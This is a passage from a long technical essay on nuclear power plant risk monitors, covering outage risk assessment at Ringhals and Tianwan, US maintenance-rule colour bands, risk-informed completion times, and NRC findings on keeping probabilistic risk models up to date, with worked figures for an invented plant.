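Ringhals does almost all of its maintenance while the reactor is shut down, so it uses the monitor mainly to assess outage plans. Engineers take the dates of heavy lifts and changes of plant mode from the outage schedule, and identify the affected equipment from work orders and standard isolations. They don't yet know how operators will line up the systems, so they use the line-ups from the ordinary PRA and assume that every electrical division is available when nobody is working on it.

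The work orders cause more trouble because each one lists all the equipment that a job affects, and the first calculation treats everything on the list as out of service. A valve may be listed only because the crew has to check the flow through it. Bjereld reports that this calculation greatly overestimates the risk, and that correcting it is necessary but takes a lot of time.

Engineers make the corrections after talking to the planners. In one assessment, they found that crews would keep the steam relief valves open while working on them, so the valves could still release steam. The schedule showed simultaneous tests on duplicate cooling systems, but the crews intended to do them one after another. Another project put the air compressors out of service for the whole outage, although the plant would take compressed air from the neighbouring reactor and had brought in backup diesels. Bjereld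 thinks the real risk was probably lower than calculated, but nobody quantified the difference. A monitor can account for temporary equipment only after somebody adds it to the model.

The assessment 30 days before the outage is more detailed than the one at 120 days, mainly because more work orders exist by then. For the review after the outage, the operating log shows the actual line-ups and when the plant changed mode, and the work system shows when the jobs actually took place.

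Whether a job is acceptable can depend on the plant's mode. Before the spring 2023 outage at Tianwan Unit 1, planners had scheduled work on a steam release valve during normal cold shutdown, which would have put the plant in the red zone. They moved it to the start of the next stage, maintenance cold shutdown. They also separated work on two sets of isolation valves, because having both out of service together would have put the plant in the orange zone. In the revised plan, the risk peaked in the yellow zone. The analysis does not cover the refuelling stage, which took more than five of the outage's 28 days.

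The colours can mislead when the plant changes mode. Zhao and colleagues calculated the effect of a week's work on the transformer that supplies the plant during startup. At full power, the work raises the CDF by 28 percent and the plant stays in the green zone. In maintenance cold shutdown, it raises the CDF by only 4 percent, but the plant is in the yellow zone because the CDF is already about five times as high as at full power. A planner who looked only at the colour would prefer to do the work at full power, where it adds slightly more risk per day. Zheng and colleagues had listed a related limitation in 2014. The monitor used one set of limits for every mode, so a shutdown plant could be in the yellow zone with nothing out of service.

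A risk monitor also needs other inputs during shutdown. At the American plant, the group that analyses the reactor core calculates the time to boiling, and risk analysts enter a curve showing how the fuel's heat falls each day. Moreno and colleagues say that analysts assess the outage schedule at least four times, from four months to one month before the outage. During the outage, they review the plant's actual state over the past 24 hours and the work planned for the next 24.

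### Equipment that nobody entered

The import errors at Ringhals made the risk look too high. Planners have a reason to question a high risk figure because it interferes with their work. But nobody has a reason to check when a missing entry makes the risk look too low.

Staff at the American plant would make this error if they entered the loss of a shared system in only one of its two models. Suppose the invented plant shares a diesel with a neighbouring reactor, and staff record the diesel's outage only for the neighbour. The plant's monitor then shows a CDF of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, but the true figure is 16 times as high. If a crew also removes the pump, the monitor shows 9.5 × 10⁻⁵, but the true figure is 1.55 × 10⁻³. Under the Chinese limits, the monitor would show yellow when the plant was in the red zone.

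Moreno and colleagues describe a check that could catch the omission. Coordinators make the first assessment four weeks before the work. A risk analyst reviews it one week before, looking for jobs the coordinators accidentally left out, jobs that affect the other reactor, and work in the switchyard. Control room staff review the assessment again at the start of each shift, and a senior operator enters any sudden failure. The one-week review cannot catch a shared component that fails on the day of the work, so the operator has to remember to enter the failure in the second model too.

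Several departments may also have to exchange information before anyone can enter it in the monitor. In 2007 NRC inspectors found that staff at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona had not considered risk when coordinating work in the switchyard, and had not communicated with each other as the work required. The agency calculated the resulting error in the plant's risk estimate and rated the finding of very low safety significance.

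Some configuration changes don't involve a work order for any component in the model. For example, scaffolding can block a sprinkler, and a crew can open a fire barrier to run a cable through it. In EPRI's survey, more than 80 percent of plants counted alterations such as scaffolding as configuration changes, but only 4 percent always evaluated them. Only 22 percent always evaluated changes in line-up. EPRI suggests the figure is low because many line-ups have little effect on risk.

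NRC inspectors walk through the plant to look for blocked sprinklers and open barriers. When a plant relies on a calculated time limit for a repair, they may also check that the equipment counted as available is available. If they find an assessment missing or wrong, the plant may have to do or redo it, even after the work is over. Inspectors have to supply the actual times each item left service and returned for an independent recalculation. A plant that kept only the planned times could not reconstruct the risk it had run.

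### Data that changes over years

Plants update failure rates and model logic through a slower process. The NRC's inspection procedure says plants should typically update their models every two refuelling outages, or about every three to four years for most American reactors. At the two-unit plant, risk analysts review modifications and new procedures as they arise and record those that could affect the model. They add a change to the monitor at once if its effect is large enough, and otherwise include it in the next periodic update.

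Tianwan's software requires the engineer who loads a new model to say why the model changed. If the plant itself has changed, for example by gaining a pump, the new model applies from that date and the earlier results stand. If the engineer is correcting an error, the new model replaces the old one, since the earlier results were wrong too. The software can do this because it stores the configuration history separately from the PRA.

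Zhao and colleagues say that Tianwan's shutdown model relies on some systems that the plant's operating rules do not require during shutdown, which lowers the calculated baseline risk. Staff could take such a system out of service without breaking a rule, but they must still record the outage, or the monitor would continue to count the system as a safeguard. Zhao and colleagues also want better data on failure probabilities and initiating events, more stable connections to the plant's data systems and faster calculations.

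Some probabilities that look like long-term data should change with the configuration. For example, an operator is less likely to start a backup pump in time if the instrument that shows the need for it is out of service. In 2007, only 22 percent of the plants in EPRI's survey adjusted the probabilities of human actions when staff took key equipment out of service. The rest used the same probabilities as in the ordinary PRA.

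An outdated failure rate usually distorts the result less than an unrecorded outage, but it affects every configuration until someone corrects it. If the invented plant's diesels really fail 6 percent of the time instead of 3 percent, the CDF with one diesel out is 3.05 × 10⁻⁵, about twice what the monitor shows. The full error affects any comparison with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. If the limit is a multiple of the baseline, much of the error cancels out because the baseline is also too low. The monitor shows a 16-fold increase, while the true increase is 13-fold.

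## How United States rules turn calculated risk into time limits

A plant has to act on a risk monitor's result only if a rule requires it. American plants work under two such rules. The maintenance rule requires them to assess risk before taking equipment out of service, but lets each plant decide how much risk is acceptable. The technical specifications in a plant's licence limit how long important equipment may stay out of service, and some plants are now allowed to calculate those limits from their current risk.

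### The maintenance rule

The NRC's maintenance rule, section 50.65 of its regulations, covers risk in paragraph (a)(4), which EPRI's *Risk-Managed Technical Specifications (RMTS) Guidelines* (2004) quotes. Before maintenance, including tests and repairs, the plant "shall assess and manage the increase in risk" that the work may cause. The plant may limit the assessment to equipment that matters to public health and safety. The paragraph gives no numbers, such as a maximum CDF or a time limit for the work.

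The original 1991 version of the rule said only that plants should take account of the equipment already out of service. The NRC made the assessment compulsory in 1999, when plants were doing much more maintenance with the reactor running. According to Weglian, doing maintenance during operation shortens refuelling outages and leaves a company more electricity to sell. It also means that a reactor runs at full power while some of its safety equipment is out of service.

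The older limits in the licence did not control that risk well, because each one covers a single system. Robert Tjader, the NRC official who coordinated the move to calculated limits, made this point at a hearing in April 2006 (NRC, *Official Transcript of Proceedings*, 2006). In the invented plant with two diesels and a pump, a crew could take one diesel and the pump out of service together and obey the time limit for each, even though the plant's CDF would be about 1,600 times its normal level.

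Paragraph (a)(4) is still in force. Under the NRC's September 2026 inspection procedure, inspectors review at least 10 risk assessments a year at a site with one reactor and 12 at most sites with two. They check that each assessment is complete, that the plant placed itself in the right risk band under its own procedures, and that staff kept the required precautions in place for the whole job.

The NRC is rewriting many of its other rules under a presidential order of May 2025. In a letter to the agency's chairman, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 47 regulations and 27 rulemakings. Two large proposals cover reactors, and neither appears to change the maintenance rule, section 50.65. The July 2026 proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, does not list the section in its summary of major changes. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul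 Proposed* (Hale, 2026) does not include it in its list of changes in the September proposal.

But the July proposal would give calculated risk a larger role elsewhere. A plant could use its CDF and LERF to show that a permanent modification raises risk so little that it needs no prior approval. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency hoped to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

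### Four colours

Weglian describes the colour bands that risk monitors usually use. In the green band, normal work controls are enough. In the yellow band, staff take some extra precautions, and in the orange band they take more. A plant never enters the red band voluntarily. If a breakdown puts it there, staff control the risk closely until they can reduce it or shut the reactor down.

The precautions include telling everyone on site the colour, briefing operators on what they would have to do in an accident, working around the clock, and postponing other jobs. Some of these lower the real risk without changing the calculated risk. For example, an operator who has just rehearsed starting a pump by hand is more likely to succeed, but the failure probability in the PRA usually stays the same.

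The bands can be based on current risk or on accumulated risk. In Weglian's example of limits on current risk, the yellow band starts at 2 times the baseline CDF, the orange band at 10 times and the red band at 20 times. The invented plant is therefore in the orange band with one diesel out (16 times the baseline) and in the red band with the pump out (100 times).

Under typical limits on accumulated risk, yellow starts at an ICDP of 1 in a million, orange at 5 in a million and red at 10 in a million. The invented plant with its pump out would then stay green for almost four days and turn red on day 39. Weglian says that limits on momentary risk are typically much stricter, and that most American utilities are moving to limits on accumulated risk.

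### Why a safer plant can get a worse colour

Weglian points out a flaw in setting limits as multiples of the baseline risk. A plant that lowers its baseline reaches the limits more easily. Suppose the invented plant gives each diesel its own fuel tank, which lowers the chance that a common cause disables both from 0.001 to 0.0001. The baseline CDF falls from 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷, and the CDF with one diesel out falls slightly, from 1.55 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.51 × 10⁻⁵. The plant is now safer in both configurations, but taking out one diesel multiplies the risk by 30 instead of 16. This moves the job from orange to red, and the plant may no longer choose to do it.

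Weglian proposes deriving the limit on momentary risk from a limit on accumulated risk. For example, the yellow band could begin at the increase in risk that would add 1 in a million over seven days, and the orange band at the increase that would add the same amount in three. These increases are 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, whatever the baseline. The invented plant would then be green with one diesel out, yellow with the pump out and orange with both out, and the new fuel tanks would not count against it.

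Accumulated limits avoid the problem because they measure the added risk directly, but they are slow to flag a dangerous configuration. The invented plant is in its most dangerous configuration when a diesel and the pump are both out, yet its accumulated risk stays in the green band for the first 5.7 hours. A ban on voluntarily entering the red band therefore works only if planners apply it to the total risk that the whole job will accumulate, or if the plant also keeps a momentary limit.

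A plant that tracks accumulated risk also needs a rule for when to reset the total to zero. Each routine three-day diesel outage at the invented plant adds 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to the total. Without a reset, the ninth such outage would turn the plant yellow, and it could never return to green. Weglian suggests resetting the total every week, to match the work schedule, or whenever the risk drops close enough to the baseline.

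Either reset rule can hide risk. A six-day pump outage adds 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, enough for the yellow band, but if a weekly reset falls in the middle, the monitor shows two outages of 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ and stays green. Resetting only when risk is back near the baseline prevents that. But a crew could still return the pump to service for an hour halfway through and start again from zero, so a plant also needs a total over a longer period.

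### Fixed repair times

The technical specifications list the minimum equipment a plant needs to operate. When the plant falls below the minimum, NRC regulations require it to shut down or take the remedial action that its licence permits. The time limits are set in each plant's licence, not in the regulations. They are called completion times, and they are the hours or days allowed for restoring the equipment. Tjader said that engineers set the original times by judgement, without a PRA, and that the times were "very conservative" but had a good safety record.

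A plant that needs more time than its licence allows can ask the NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion, a one-time permission to keep running. According to Weglian, the request relies on a detailed risk assessment of every configuration planned for the extra period. Tjader told the hearing that the agency approved most such requests. He thought calculated limits would mostly remove the paperwork from decisions that plants and the agency already made based on risk.

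### How a risk-informed completion time works

A risk-informed completion time (RICT) is a time limit that a plant calculates from its current risk. Once a plant has a licence amendment to use RICTs, it can extend a repair without asking permission each time. The NRC's model text for these amendments bases the method on *Risk Informed Technical Specifications Initiative 4b* (2012), a guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

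The existing completion time remains as the "front-stop". If the crew finishes within it, the plant usually doesn't need a RICT. To continue past it, staff calculate when the accumulated risk will reach two levels. They must have extra precautions in place by the time the ICDP reaches 1 in a million, and must have restored the equipment by the time it reaches 1 in 100,000. As in the Chinese scheme, a limit for large early releases applies instead if it is shorter, according to Andrew Howe, an NRC risk analyst who spoke at the hearing. However low the calculated risk, the extended time can't exceed a "back-stop" of 30 days. When time runs out, the plant has to follow the action in its licence, which can mean shutting down.

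These levels come from Weglian's July 2026 tutorial. One sentence in the NRC's inspection procedure gives 1 in a million for both, which is probably loose wording, because it would leave no time between taking precautions and reaching the time limit.

The table applies these limits to the invented plant.

| Configuration | Band by multiple of baseline | ICDP reaches 1 in a million | ICDP reaches 1 in 100,000 | Shortest limit |
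|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diesel out for planned work | Orange (16 times) | 25 days | 251 days | 30-day ceiling |
| One diesel failed, the other untested | Red (32 times) | 12 days | 123 days | 30-day ceiling |
| Pump out | Red (100 times) | 3.9 days | 39 days | 30-day ceiling |
| One diesel and the pump out | Red (1,600 times) | 5.7 hours | 57 hours | Calculated limit |

EPRI's 2004 guidelines explain the 30-day ceiling by noting that some fixed completion times were already that long and that many plants would need up to a month for the most complicated repairs. EPRI expected that RICTs would rarely exceed about two weeks. At the hearing, Tjader agreed that the ceiling provided defence in depth, an extra layer of protection in case another one fails.

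The ceiling protects against errors in the model much better in some configurations than in others. With one diesel out, the ceiling would end the outage before the ICDP reached 1 in 100,000 even if the model understated the added risk by a factor of eight. With the diesel and the pump both out, a mistake would be more dangerous, and the plant depends entirely on the calculation because the ceiling is almost 13 times as long as the calculated limit.

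### When the configuration changes during a repair

Staff recalculate the RICT each time equipment leaves service or returns. Suppose one diesel at the invented plant has been out for ten days when the pump breaks. The diesel's outage has already added 4 × 10⁻⁷ to the chance of core damage. The plant now has 3.4 hours to put extra precautions in place and 54 hours before it reaches the final limit. If the crew repairs the pump within 20 hours, the calculated limit moves months away and the 30-day ceiling applies again.

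The ceiling still runs from when the diesel went out of service, not from the pump's failure. Thomas Kress, a member of the committee that held the hearing, found this single clock "a little strange". He also asked whether a plant running out of time could gain more by restoring some other system, and Tjader confirmed that it could. This gives staff a reason to restore first whatever reduces the risk fastest, even if a different component started the clock.

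### Conditions on the calculation

RICTs require more of the model than (a)(4) does. Howe said the calculation has to include fires and any significant outside hazards whose risk depends on the plant's configuration. The programme was originally meant to cover every operating mode, but its designers concentrated on those covered by existing PRAs because plants had no standard PRA for shutdown.

When a component fails unexpectedly, the plant must allow for common cause failure, the possibility that whatever disabled that component will also disable others. In comments on an August 2005 draft of the guidelines, NRC staff wanted the calculation to include the higher chance that the remaining components would fail, unless the plant could rule out a common cause. The current inspection procedure is more lenient if the plant cannot be confident, before the fixed completion time expires, that the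 other components are sound. The plant may then either include the higher probability in the calculation or take extra precautions that the calculation has not already counted.

The choice makes a large difference when the limit is short. If a diesel on the invented plant fails while the pump is out, and nobody has tested the other diesel, the calculated limit is 29 hours with the allowance and 57 hours without it. Operators who chose extra precautions instead could keep the 57 hours, but they would need to believe that the precautions halved the risk.

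Inspectors also check that a plant using a RICT hasn't accidentally lost an entire safety function. Some licences allow a RICT after such a loss, but with extra constraints. At the invented plant, removing the pump leaves nothing that can cool the fuel without electricity. If the licence treats cooling without electricity as a separate safety function, the plant could not use an ordinary RICT for the pump, even though the calculation allows 39 days.

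More often, plant staff must judge whether equipment that fails a licence requirement might still work. A pump may be legally "inoperable" because of a missing document, for example, but still able to pump. Staff may count it as functional in the calculation if they can justify this in writing. With one diesel out at the invented plant, counting an inoperable pump as functional raises the limit from 57 hours to 30 days, so inspectors check that the reasoning is credible and technically sound.

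The programme also requires plants to add up the risk from all the time they spend beyond the fixed completion times. The total over 52 weeks must stay within what the NRC's guide for permanent plant changes treats as small. For core damage, the upper limit is an increase of 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) per year. A single outage that used its whole RICT would therefore reach the yearly limit. A 30-day diesel outage on the invented plant adds 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, so the plant could have eight in a year. The yearly limit also constrains a plant that keeps its individual outages short by returning equipment to service for an hour between them.

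The NRC suggests that inspectors spend little time on a RICT whose margin still exceeds a factor of ten after allowing for errors in the calculation. It gives priority to RICTs that depend on new PRA methods or changed assumptions. This saves effort, but a serious omission in the model can also make the margin look wide.

### Entering a high-risk configuration on purpose

The 57 hours in the table do not allow the invented plant to take a diesel and the pump out of service at will. At 1,600 times the baseline, this configuration is far into Weglian's red band, which a plant never enters voluntarily. The Chinese limits would forbid it too. Under EPRI's less absolute 2004 guidelines, a plant may choose a high-risk condition only if it has properly evaluated the combined risk and taken suitable precautions.

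For this plant, then, the 57-hour limit applies to breakdowns, such as a pump failing while a diesel generator is already taken apart. Draft guidelines that Pietrangelo (2006), a director at the Nuclear Energy Institute, sent to the NRC emphasize this use. They would require the plant to assess unplanned combinations promptly and would treat a high-risk configuration as a breach of the licence condition that triggers the required action. Under the maintenance rule alone, the plant would have to manage the risk, but the calculation would not by itself set a deadline for shutting down.

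### Objections at the 2006 hearing

The hearing took place before subcommittees of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews the agency's safety decisions. George Apostolakis, who chaired the hearing, was more worried about the risk monitors than about the PRAs they were built from. Industry reviewers examined each PRA in detail, but nobody had a comparable process for checking how a plant converted its PRA into a real-time tool. For example, the draft guidelines called for plants to account for common cause failure but gave no method for doing so. Apostolakis wanted to see worked examples from actual plants, including the treatment of human error.

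Tjader acknowledged that the agency had no formal review for the monitors. He promised that staff would set criteria for accepting the tools and then visit every plant that applied. Howe added that the visiting analysts would look specifically at the conversion. He had once converted a PRA and told the committee, "How successful I was I'm not sure". Otto Maynard, another member, suggested choosing a few configurations and following each one through the software in complete detail.

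Checking a sample is easier for some designs than for others. The South Texas plant, one of the pilots, looked up its risk in a database of more than 20,000 configurations solved in advance. Reviewers can compare any stored answer with the full PRA. Fort Calhoun and San Onofre used monitors that tracked the plant's configuration. With a live monitor, reviewers also have to test how the software translates a new configuration into a calculation.

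Apostolakis also worried that a company might later cite the approval to justify some other use of a risk monitor. He believed the agency's rules had never before relied on one to determine what a plant had to do. Tjader replied that the approval would cover only this application and that plants would have to keep both the PRA and the monitor up to date.

Tjader said that two more plants had volunteered as pilots and then withdrawn. One had a staffing problem, and he thought the other could not afford to upgrade its PRA in time. Apostolakis asked whether some plants had received review comments and not acted on them. Biff Bradley of the Nuclear Energy Institute answered that plants had dealt with the major findings over the previous year. But he said that to use RICTs they had to meet a stricter standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, so a plant could resolve every finding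 from its earlier review and still not qualify.

Longer outages drew less criticism, at least in the opening part of the hearing. Before anyone objected, Stephen Hess of EPRI said he expected extensions to be the exception, mostly for a breakdown in the middle of a work week. The 30-day limit does not enforce that expectation. The yearly total restrains routine use somewhat, but it would still allow the invented plant to run with one diesel for eight months of the year.

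In March 2007, a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards considered the staff's review of the industry guideline (*Minutes of the Meeting of the Subcommittee*, 2007). Apostolakis was reluctant to write a letter to the Commission before the staff had visited the pilot plants.

### What the claimed benefits rest on

The strongest claims for these rules come from the industry. Weglian writes that the maintenance rule and maintenance at power together had a "profound effect" on American plants, with companies paying more attention to unreliable systems, equipment working better, unplanned outages falling, refuelling outages becoming shorter, and plants selling more electricity. EPRI's 2004 guidelines describe the risk programmes as cost-effective and say that regular use has encouraged a good safety culture at well-run plants. Neither source gives figures, and EPRI has an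 interest in a favourable assessment because it develops the Phoenix risk monitor.

Comparing figures from before and after the rule would not show whether calculating the risk of maintenance schedules helped. The rule's other paragraphs made plants track the reliability of their equipment, which could have reduced breakdowns on its own. The rule also applied to all American plants, so there is no comparison group. Risk-informed completion times allow a better comparison because plants adopt them at different times, but adoption is voluntary, and the plants that adopt them can afford good probabilistic risk assessments and may have been better run to begin with.

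Accident counts could not show a benefit either. A hundred reactors, each with a CDF of 1 in 100,000 per year, would together average one accident every thousand years, so decades of operation could not reveal even a halving of that rate. Calculated risk responds quickly, but a fall in it proves only that planners have moved their work to configurations with lower modeled risk.

The argument for RICTs in particular is that they avoid unnecessary shutdowns. Tjader argued that fixed limits push operators towards shutting down when they should be repairing the equipment, and that each shutdown disturbs the plant and adds its own risk. Suppose the invented plant reaches its fixed limit with one diesel out and needs 12 more hours to finish the repair. Staying at power for those hours adds 2 × 10⁻⁸ to the chance of core damage. If shutting down and restarting adds more than that, the extension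 is safer. A RICT calculation finds when the risk of continuing reaches a fixed amount, but doesn't compare it with the risk of shutting down and restarting. If a plant's PRA covers only power operation, its operators cannot calculate that second risk.

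## What inspectors found when they compared risk models with plants

The NRC reviews a plant's PRA before the plant may use it to set its own repair times. According to the September 2026 inspection procedure, inspectors had no follow-up task to check that the model still matched the plant after that review. Engineers may install a generator, reroute a drain or rewrite an emergency procedure after approval. If nobody updates the PRA to match, the risk monitor gives a wrong answer even when staff enter the status of every pump correctly.

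In January 2021 the agency formed a working group to close this gap, and the group arranged to visit eight plants that already used their PRAs in approved programmes. *Summary of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Observations* (Zoulis, 2023) describes the results. Teams of four analysts generally spent a week on each visit, sometimes at the company offices where the PRA engineers work. They left the model's methods to peer reviewers and focused on whether the model reflected changes to the plant. All eight plants used their PRAs to decide how often to test equipment. Five also used them to calculate RICTs, so an error in one of those PRAs could give a crew too long to finish a repair.

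### Five gaps in the models

Zoulis describes five observations without naming the plants. Two concern the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies backup water to the steam generators so they can remove heat from the reactor. One of its pumps runs on steam and others on electricity, so a single fault is unlikely to stop them all.

At one plant, a modification connected the drains of the steam-driven pump and the electric pump room. If a major flood hits the turbine building, float valves in the electric pump room's drains must close to keep the water out. The flood model had no basic event for a valve failing to close. The plant's engineers argued that a valve failure was unlikely to coincide with a large flood, and that flood models do not usually include barrier failures.

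The argument about likelihood holds for an average year but can fail in a particular configuration. Suppose such a flood happens once in a thousand years, the valve fails once in a hundred floods, and the plant's remaining means of cooling fails once in a hundred attempts. The sequence then has a frequency of 10⁻⁷ per year, which is easy to dismiss. If a crew finds the valve stuck open, the frequency is 10⁻⁵ per year, about ten times the normal CDF of the invented plant with two diesels and a pump. The monitor would still show no change, because the model has no event that staff could link to the valve.

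Another plant, with two reactors, had installed two extra diesel generators that could supply either reactor. An automatic controller connected the generators only when both were running. To use one alone, operators had to follow emergency procedures to override the controller and take further steps to restore power. The PRA treated one generator as enough, but it left out the chance that operators would fail to override the controller or that the controller would fail.

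Suppose the invented plant's diesels had this controller and operators failed to override it one time in ten. With one diesel out, the chance of having no diesel power would be 0.031 + 0.969 × 0.1, or about 0.128. The monitor would use 0.031 and show a CDF of 1.55 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the true 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. It would allow 25 days before the ICDP reached 1 in a million, but the ICDP would actually reach that level in six. As with an outdated failure rate, a limit based on multiples of the baseline would fail to reveal the error, because the baseline would also be about four times too low.

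The team then compared that plant's failure records with an industry database. The PRA engineers' notebook listed no failures of the extra diesels, but the database listed one. For the plant's main emergency diesels, the notebook listed two failures and the database six. There may have been good reasons to omit some of these failures, but the plant had documented no reasons. Tripling the failure probability of the invented plant's diesels, from 0.03 to 0.09, would raise its CDF almost fivefold. The effect would be smaller at a plant that combines its own records with industry averages.

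In the second feedwater case, a plant had installed a replacement check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction, on the pipe supplying its steam-driven pump. The PRA assumed that the system could deliver 375 gallons a minute to two of the four steam generators after a total loss of alternating-current power. If one pump failed and the valve did not close, water could escape from the working pump's supply lines into the failed pump's. The fault tree omitted this possibility, and its documentation gave no reason.

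Nobody had reviewed the valve replacement for its effect on the main accident model, because the new valve was the same as the old one. Skipping identical replacements is sensible when the aim is to find changes to the plant, but it leaves undetected any event that was missing from the model from the start. A monitor built on this model would calculate risk as if the remaining pump had its full water supply, even when the valve was stuck open.

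At a fourth plant, engineers had not evaluated the model for an electrical weakness that the NRC had described to the whole industry in 2012. Power from the grid arrives on three conductors. If one breaks, the remaining voltage may be high enough that the plant does not switch to its diesel generators, but too unbalanced for motors to run properly. Industry guidance helped plants choose between disconnecting the faulty supply automatically and sounding an alarm for operators to act on. Zoulis points out that plants following this guidance still had to consider whether their PRAs needed to include the event. If a model wrongly omitted it, the monitor would underestimate the risk of losing usable power and would show no increase in risk when the alarm was out of service.

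The fifth plant had last updated its failure data in 2016, using plant records from January 2010 to January 2016 and industry data published in 2010. Its engineers said they had postponed further updates because they were busy introducing RICTs and another risk-based programme, both of which depend on the model, and because new data usually made little difference. The monitor would understate the risk of relying on a pump that had become less reliable since 2016, and overstate it for a pump that had improved.

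This plant had evaluated the broken-phase problem and found that it changed the CDF only slightly, but its engineers had not checked the effect on RICTs. The plant's procedures allowed one outside power source to feed several sets of safety equipment at once, and in that configuration a single broken phase could affect all of them. The effect there could therefore be larger than the small change in the average CDF suggested.

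### How serious the problems were

The staff found that the plants were maintaining their models well enough to support the programmes that used them. All eight had procedures that met the intent of the industry standard. The visits were voluntary and were not inspections, so the five observations were potential problems for the plants to evaluate, not violations. Each affected plant entered its problem in the system it uses to track and correct faults. Zoulis gives no recalculated CDF for any of these problems, so their effect could have been negligible or large.

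The main weaknesses were poor documentation and dependence on individual engineers' knowledge. Most plants had a clear process for engineering changes, with a checklist that brought in the PRA group when a modification might affect the model. The group often learned of changes in operations and maintenance, and of lessons from other plants, through personal contacts and industry meetings. The memo's summary says this informality appeared at some plants, while the body says most.

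Results from eight volunteers cannot show how common such errors are across the industry. The teams also chose several items because they ranked high in importance in the PRA, which is a good way to find errors with large effects. But equipment that engineers left out of the model has no importance value, so a team would have to find it by walking through the plant or reading its drawings and procedures.

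After the visits, the agency began trial inspections of model upkeep and needed a consistent way to rate the findings. In *Establishment of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Configuration Control Inspection Cross-Regional Panels*, Felts and Franovich (2024) told inspectors to calculate a risk deficit, which is the actual incremental core damage probability minus the flawed model's value. If the deficit is no more than 1 in a million, the finding is rated green, the lowest rating. A larger deficit requires a detailed evaluation. Felts and Franovich expected most errors in model upkeep to be rated green.

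With the missing override, a seven-day outage of one diesel at the invented plant would create a deficit of 8.7 × 10⁻⁷, and the finding would be green. A ten-day outage with the same model error would create a deficit of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which needs the detailed evaluation. The rating measures how much unrecognized risk the plant ran, so even a serious omission can be green if the plant has spent little time in the configuration where it matters. For errors that have lasted for years, Felts and Franovich generally count no more than one year.

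### What inspectors check now

The procedure that took effect on 1 September 2026 includes an appendix on model upkeep. Inspectors ask how PRA engineers learn of a plant change, and whether that depends on a required sign-off or an informal conversation. They can trace a past modification or a rewritten emergency procedure through the engineers' change log into the current PRA. A rewritten procedure may change how long operators have to act, and therefore how likely they are to succeed.

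Inspectors also check whether engineers have considered the combined effect of many small changes, whether findings from earlier peer reviews are still open, and whether failure data are reasonably current. The rules for RICTs require a plant to update its risk model at least once every two refuelling outages, which is the usual interval, and to correct a known error as soon as practicable if it significantly affects the plant's time limits.

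The September version requires less of inspectors than the one it replaced. The earlier version, which the NRC issued on 1 May and put into effect on 1 July, required inspectors at most sites to look more deeply at model upkeep in two of the risk assessments they reviewed each year. The September version recommends this for "select samples" as necessary, especially after changes to equipment or procedures, and sets no number. The appendix lists the same things to check. Inspectors can now concentrate on plants that have changed, but they could also complete the year's minimum without reviewing any model in depth.

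The change came during a wider reduction in inspections. In February 2026, King, the NRC's executive director for operations, proposed changes that, together with earlier ones, would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent (King, 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*). King recommended making the review of model upkeep optional, which is closer to the September wording than to the May wording. The commissioners approved the revised programme on 25 March. They also told staff to assess the combined effects of the regulatory changes later and allowed them to adjust inspections if safety declined significantly (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

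The gap that prompted the eight visits is therefore only partly closed. Inspectors have instructions for checking a model after approval, but the procedure does not guarantee a check at any given plant in any given year.

### When inspectors want a separate calculation

When a plant's staff redo a faulty risk assessment with the same software, they can reproduce the same error. The NRC's guidance on rating findings lists reasons to ask one of the agency's risk analysts for an independent result:

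- the plant's assessment left out several systems
- the software has a notable limitation, such as not adjusting the frequency of initiating events
- the software has a known quality problem, such as disagreeing with the plant's PRA
- the calculation contains invalid assumptions or omissions

For example, software that cannot adjust initiating events might work well for months and then miss the whole increase in risk during a storm, no matter how often staff ran it.

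The NRC's analysts can do an independent calculation with the agency's own model of the plant, called a standardized plant analysis risk model. The NRC also suggests that inspectors reviewing a RICT become familiar with this model to learn which other equipment matters most during the repair.

### Testing predictions about rare accidents

None of these checks shows directly that a plant's CDF is correct, and core damage accidents are too rare to test it against experience. If accidents occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is e^(−λT). Suppose a hundred reactors run for 25 years, or 2,500 reactor-years, without an accident. Even if their true average CDF were 1.2 × 10⁻³, they would have a 5 percent chance of this record. The record is therefore good evidence only against rates above 1.2 × 10⁻³, which is 120 times a typical prediction of 10⁻⁵. Ruling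 out rates above 10⁻⁵ with the same confidence would take the hundred reactors 3,000 accident-free years.

Each part of the model is easier to test than the total. Peer reviewers can judge whether a PRA covers the right kinds of accident and uses accepted methods. An upgrade, such as a new method, requires another peer review, but routine updates do not, so a review cannot show that the model reflects later plant changes. Reviewers may also share the habits of the engineers they review. The first plant's engineers said that flood models do not usually include barrier failures. If so, a reviewer may see nothing unusual in a model that leaves them out.

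Records of component failures can test the probabilities at the bottom of the fault tree. If a model gives a diesel a 0.03 chance of failing to start, 200 attempts should produce about six failures, and twenty would show that the figure was too low. But these records do not test the logic that connects the diesel to the rest of the plant. Even if the extra diesels in the second observation started every time, the model would still be wrong about what happens when only one of them is running.

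An independent model can test that logic. If the agency's model and the plant's own PRA give very different results for the same configuration, at least one of them is wrong, and analysts can compare their cut sets to find where they differ. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models may use the same failure data or the same mistaken description of the plant. For example, an NRC analyst who did not know about the diesel controller would also leave out the override.

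Near-accidents can reveal mistakes that everyone has overlooked. The NRC tracks events that bring a plant closer to core damage, which it calls accident sequence precursors. A precursor may be an initiating event, such as a loss of outside power, or the discovery that important equipment was not working, even if it had not been needed. King reports that the yearly number of precursors fell by about 60 percent over 25 years, and that plant closures explain little of the decline.

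This fall is good evidence that American plants have become safer on average, although King cautions that it does not measure the performance of any single reactor. The fall is weaker evidence that the plants' risk models are accurate, because replacing unreliable equipment could reduce the number of precursors whether or not the PRAs described that equipment correctly. The agency also uses risk-based criteria to decide which events count, so an error in its own models could make it overlook a precursor.

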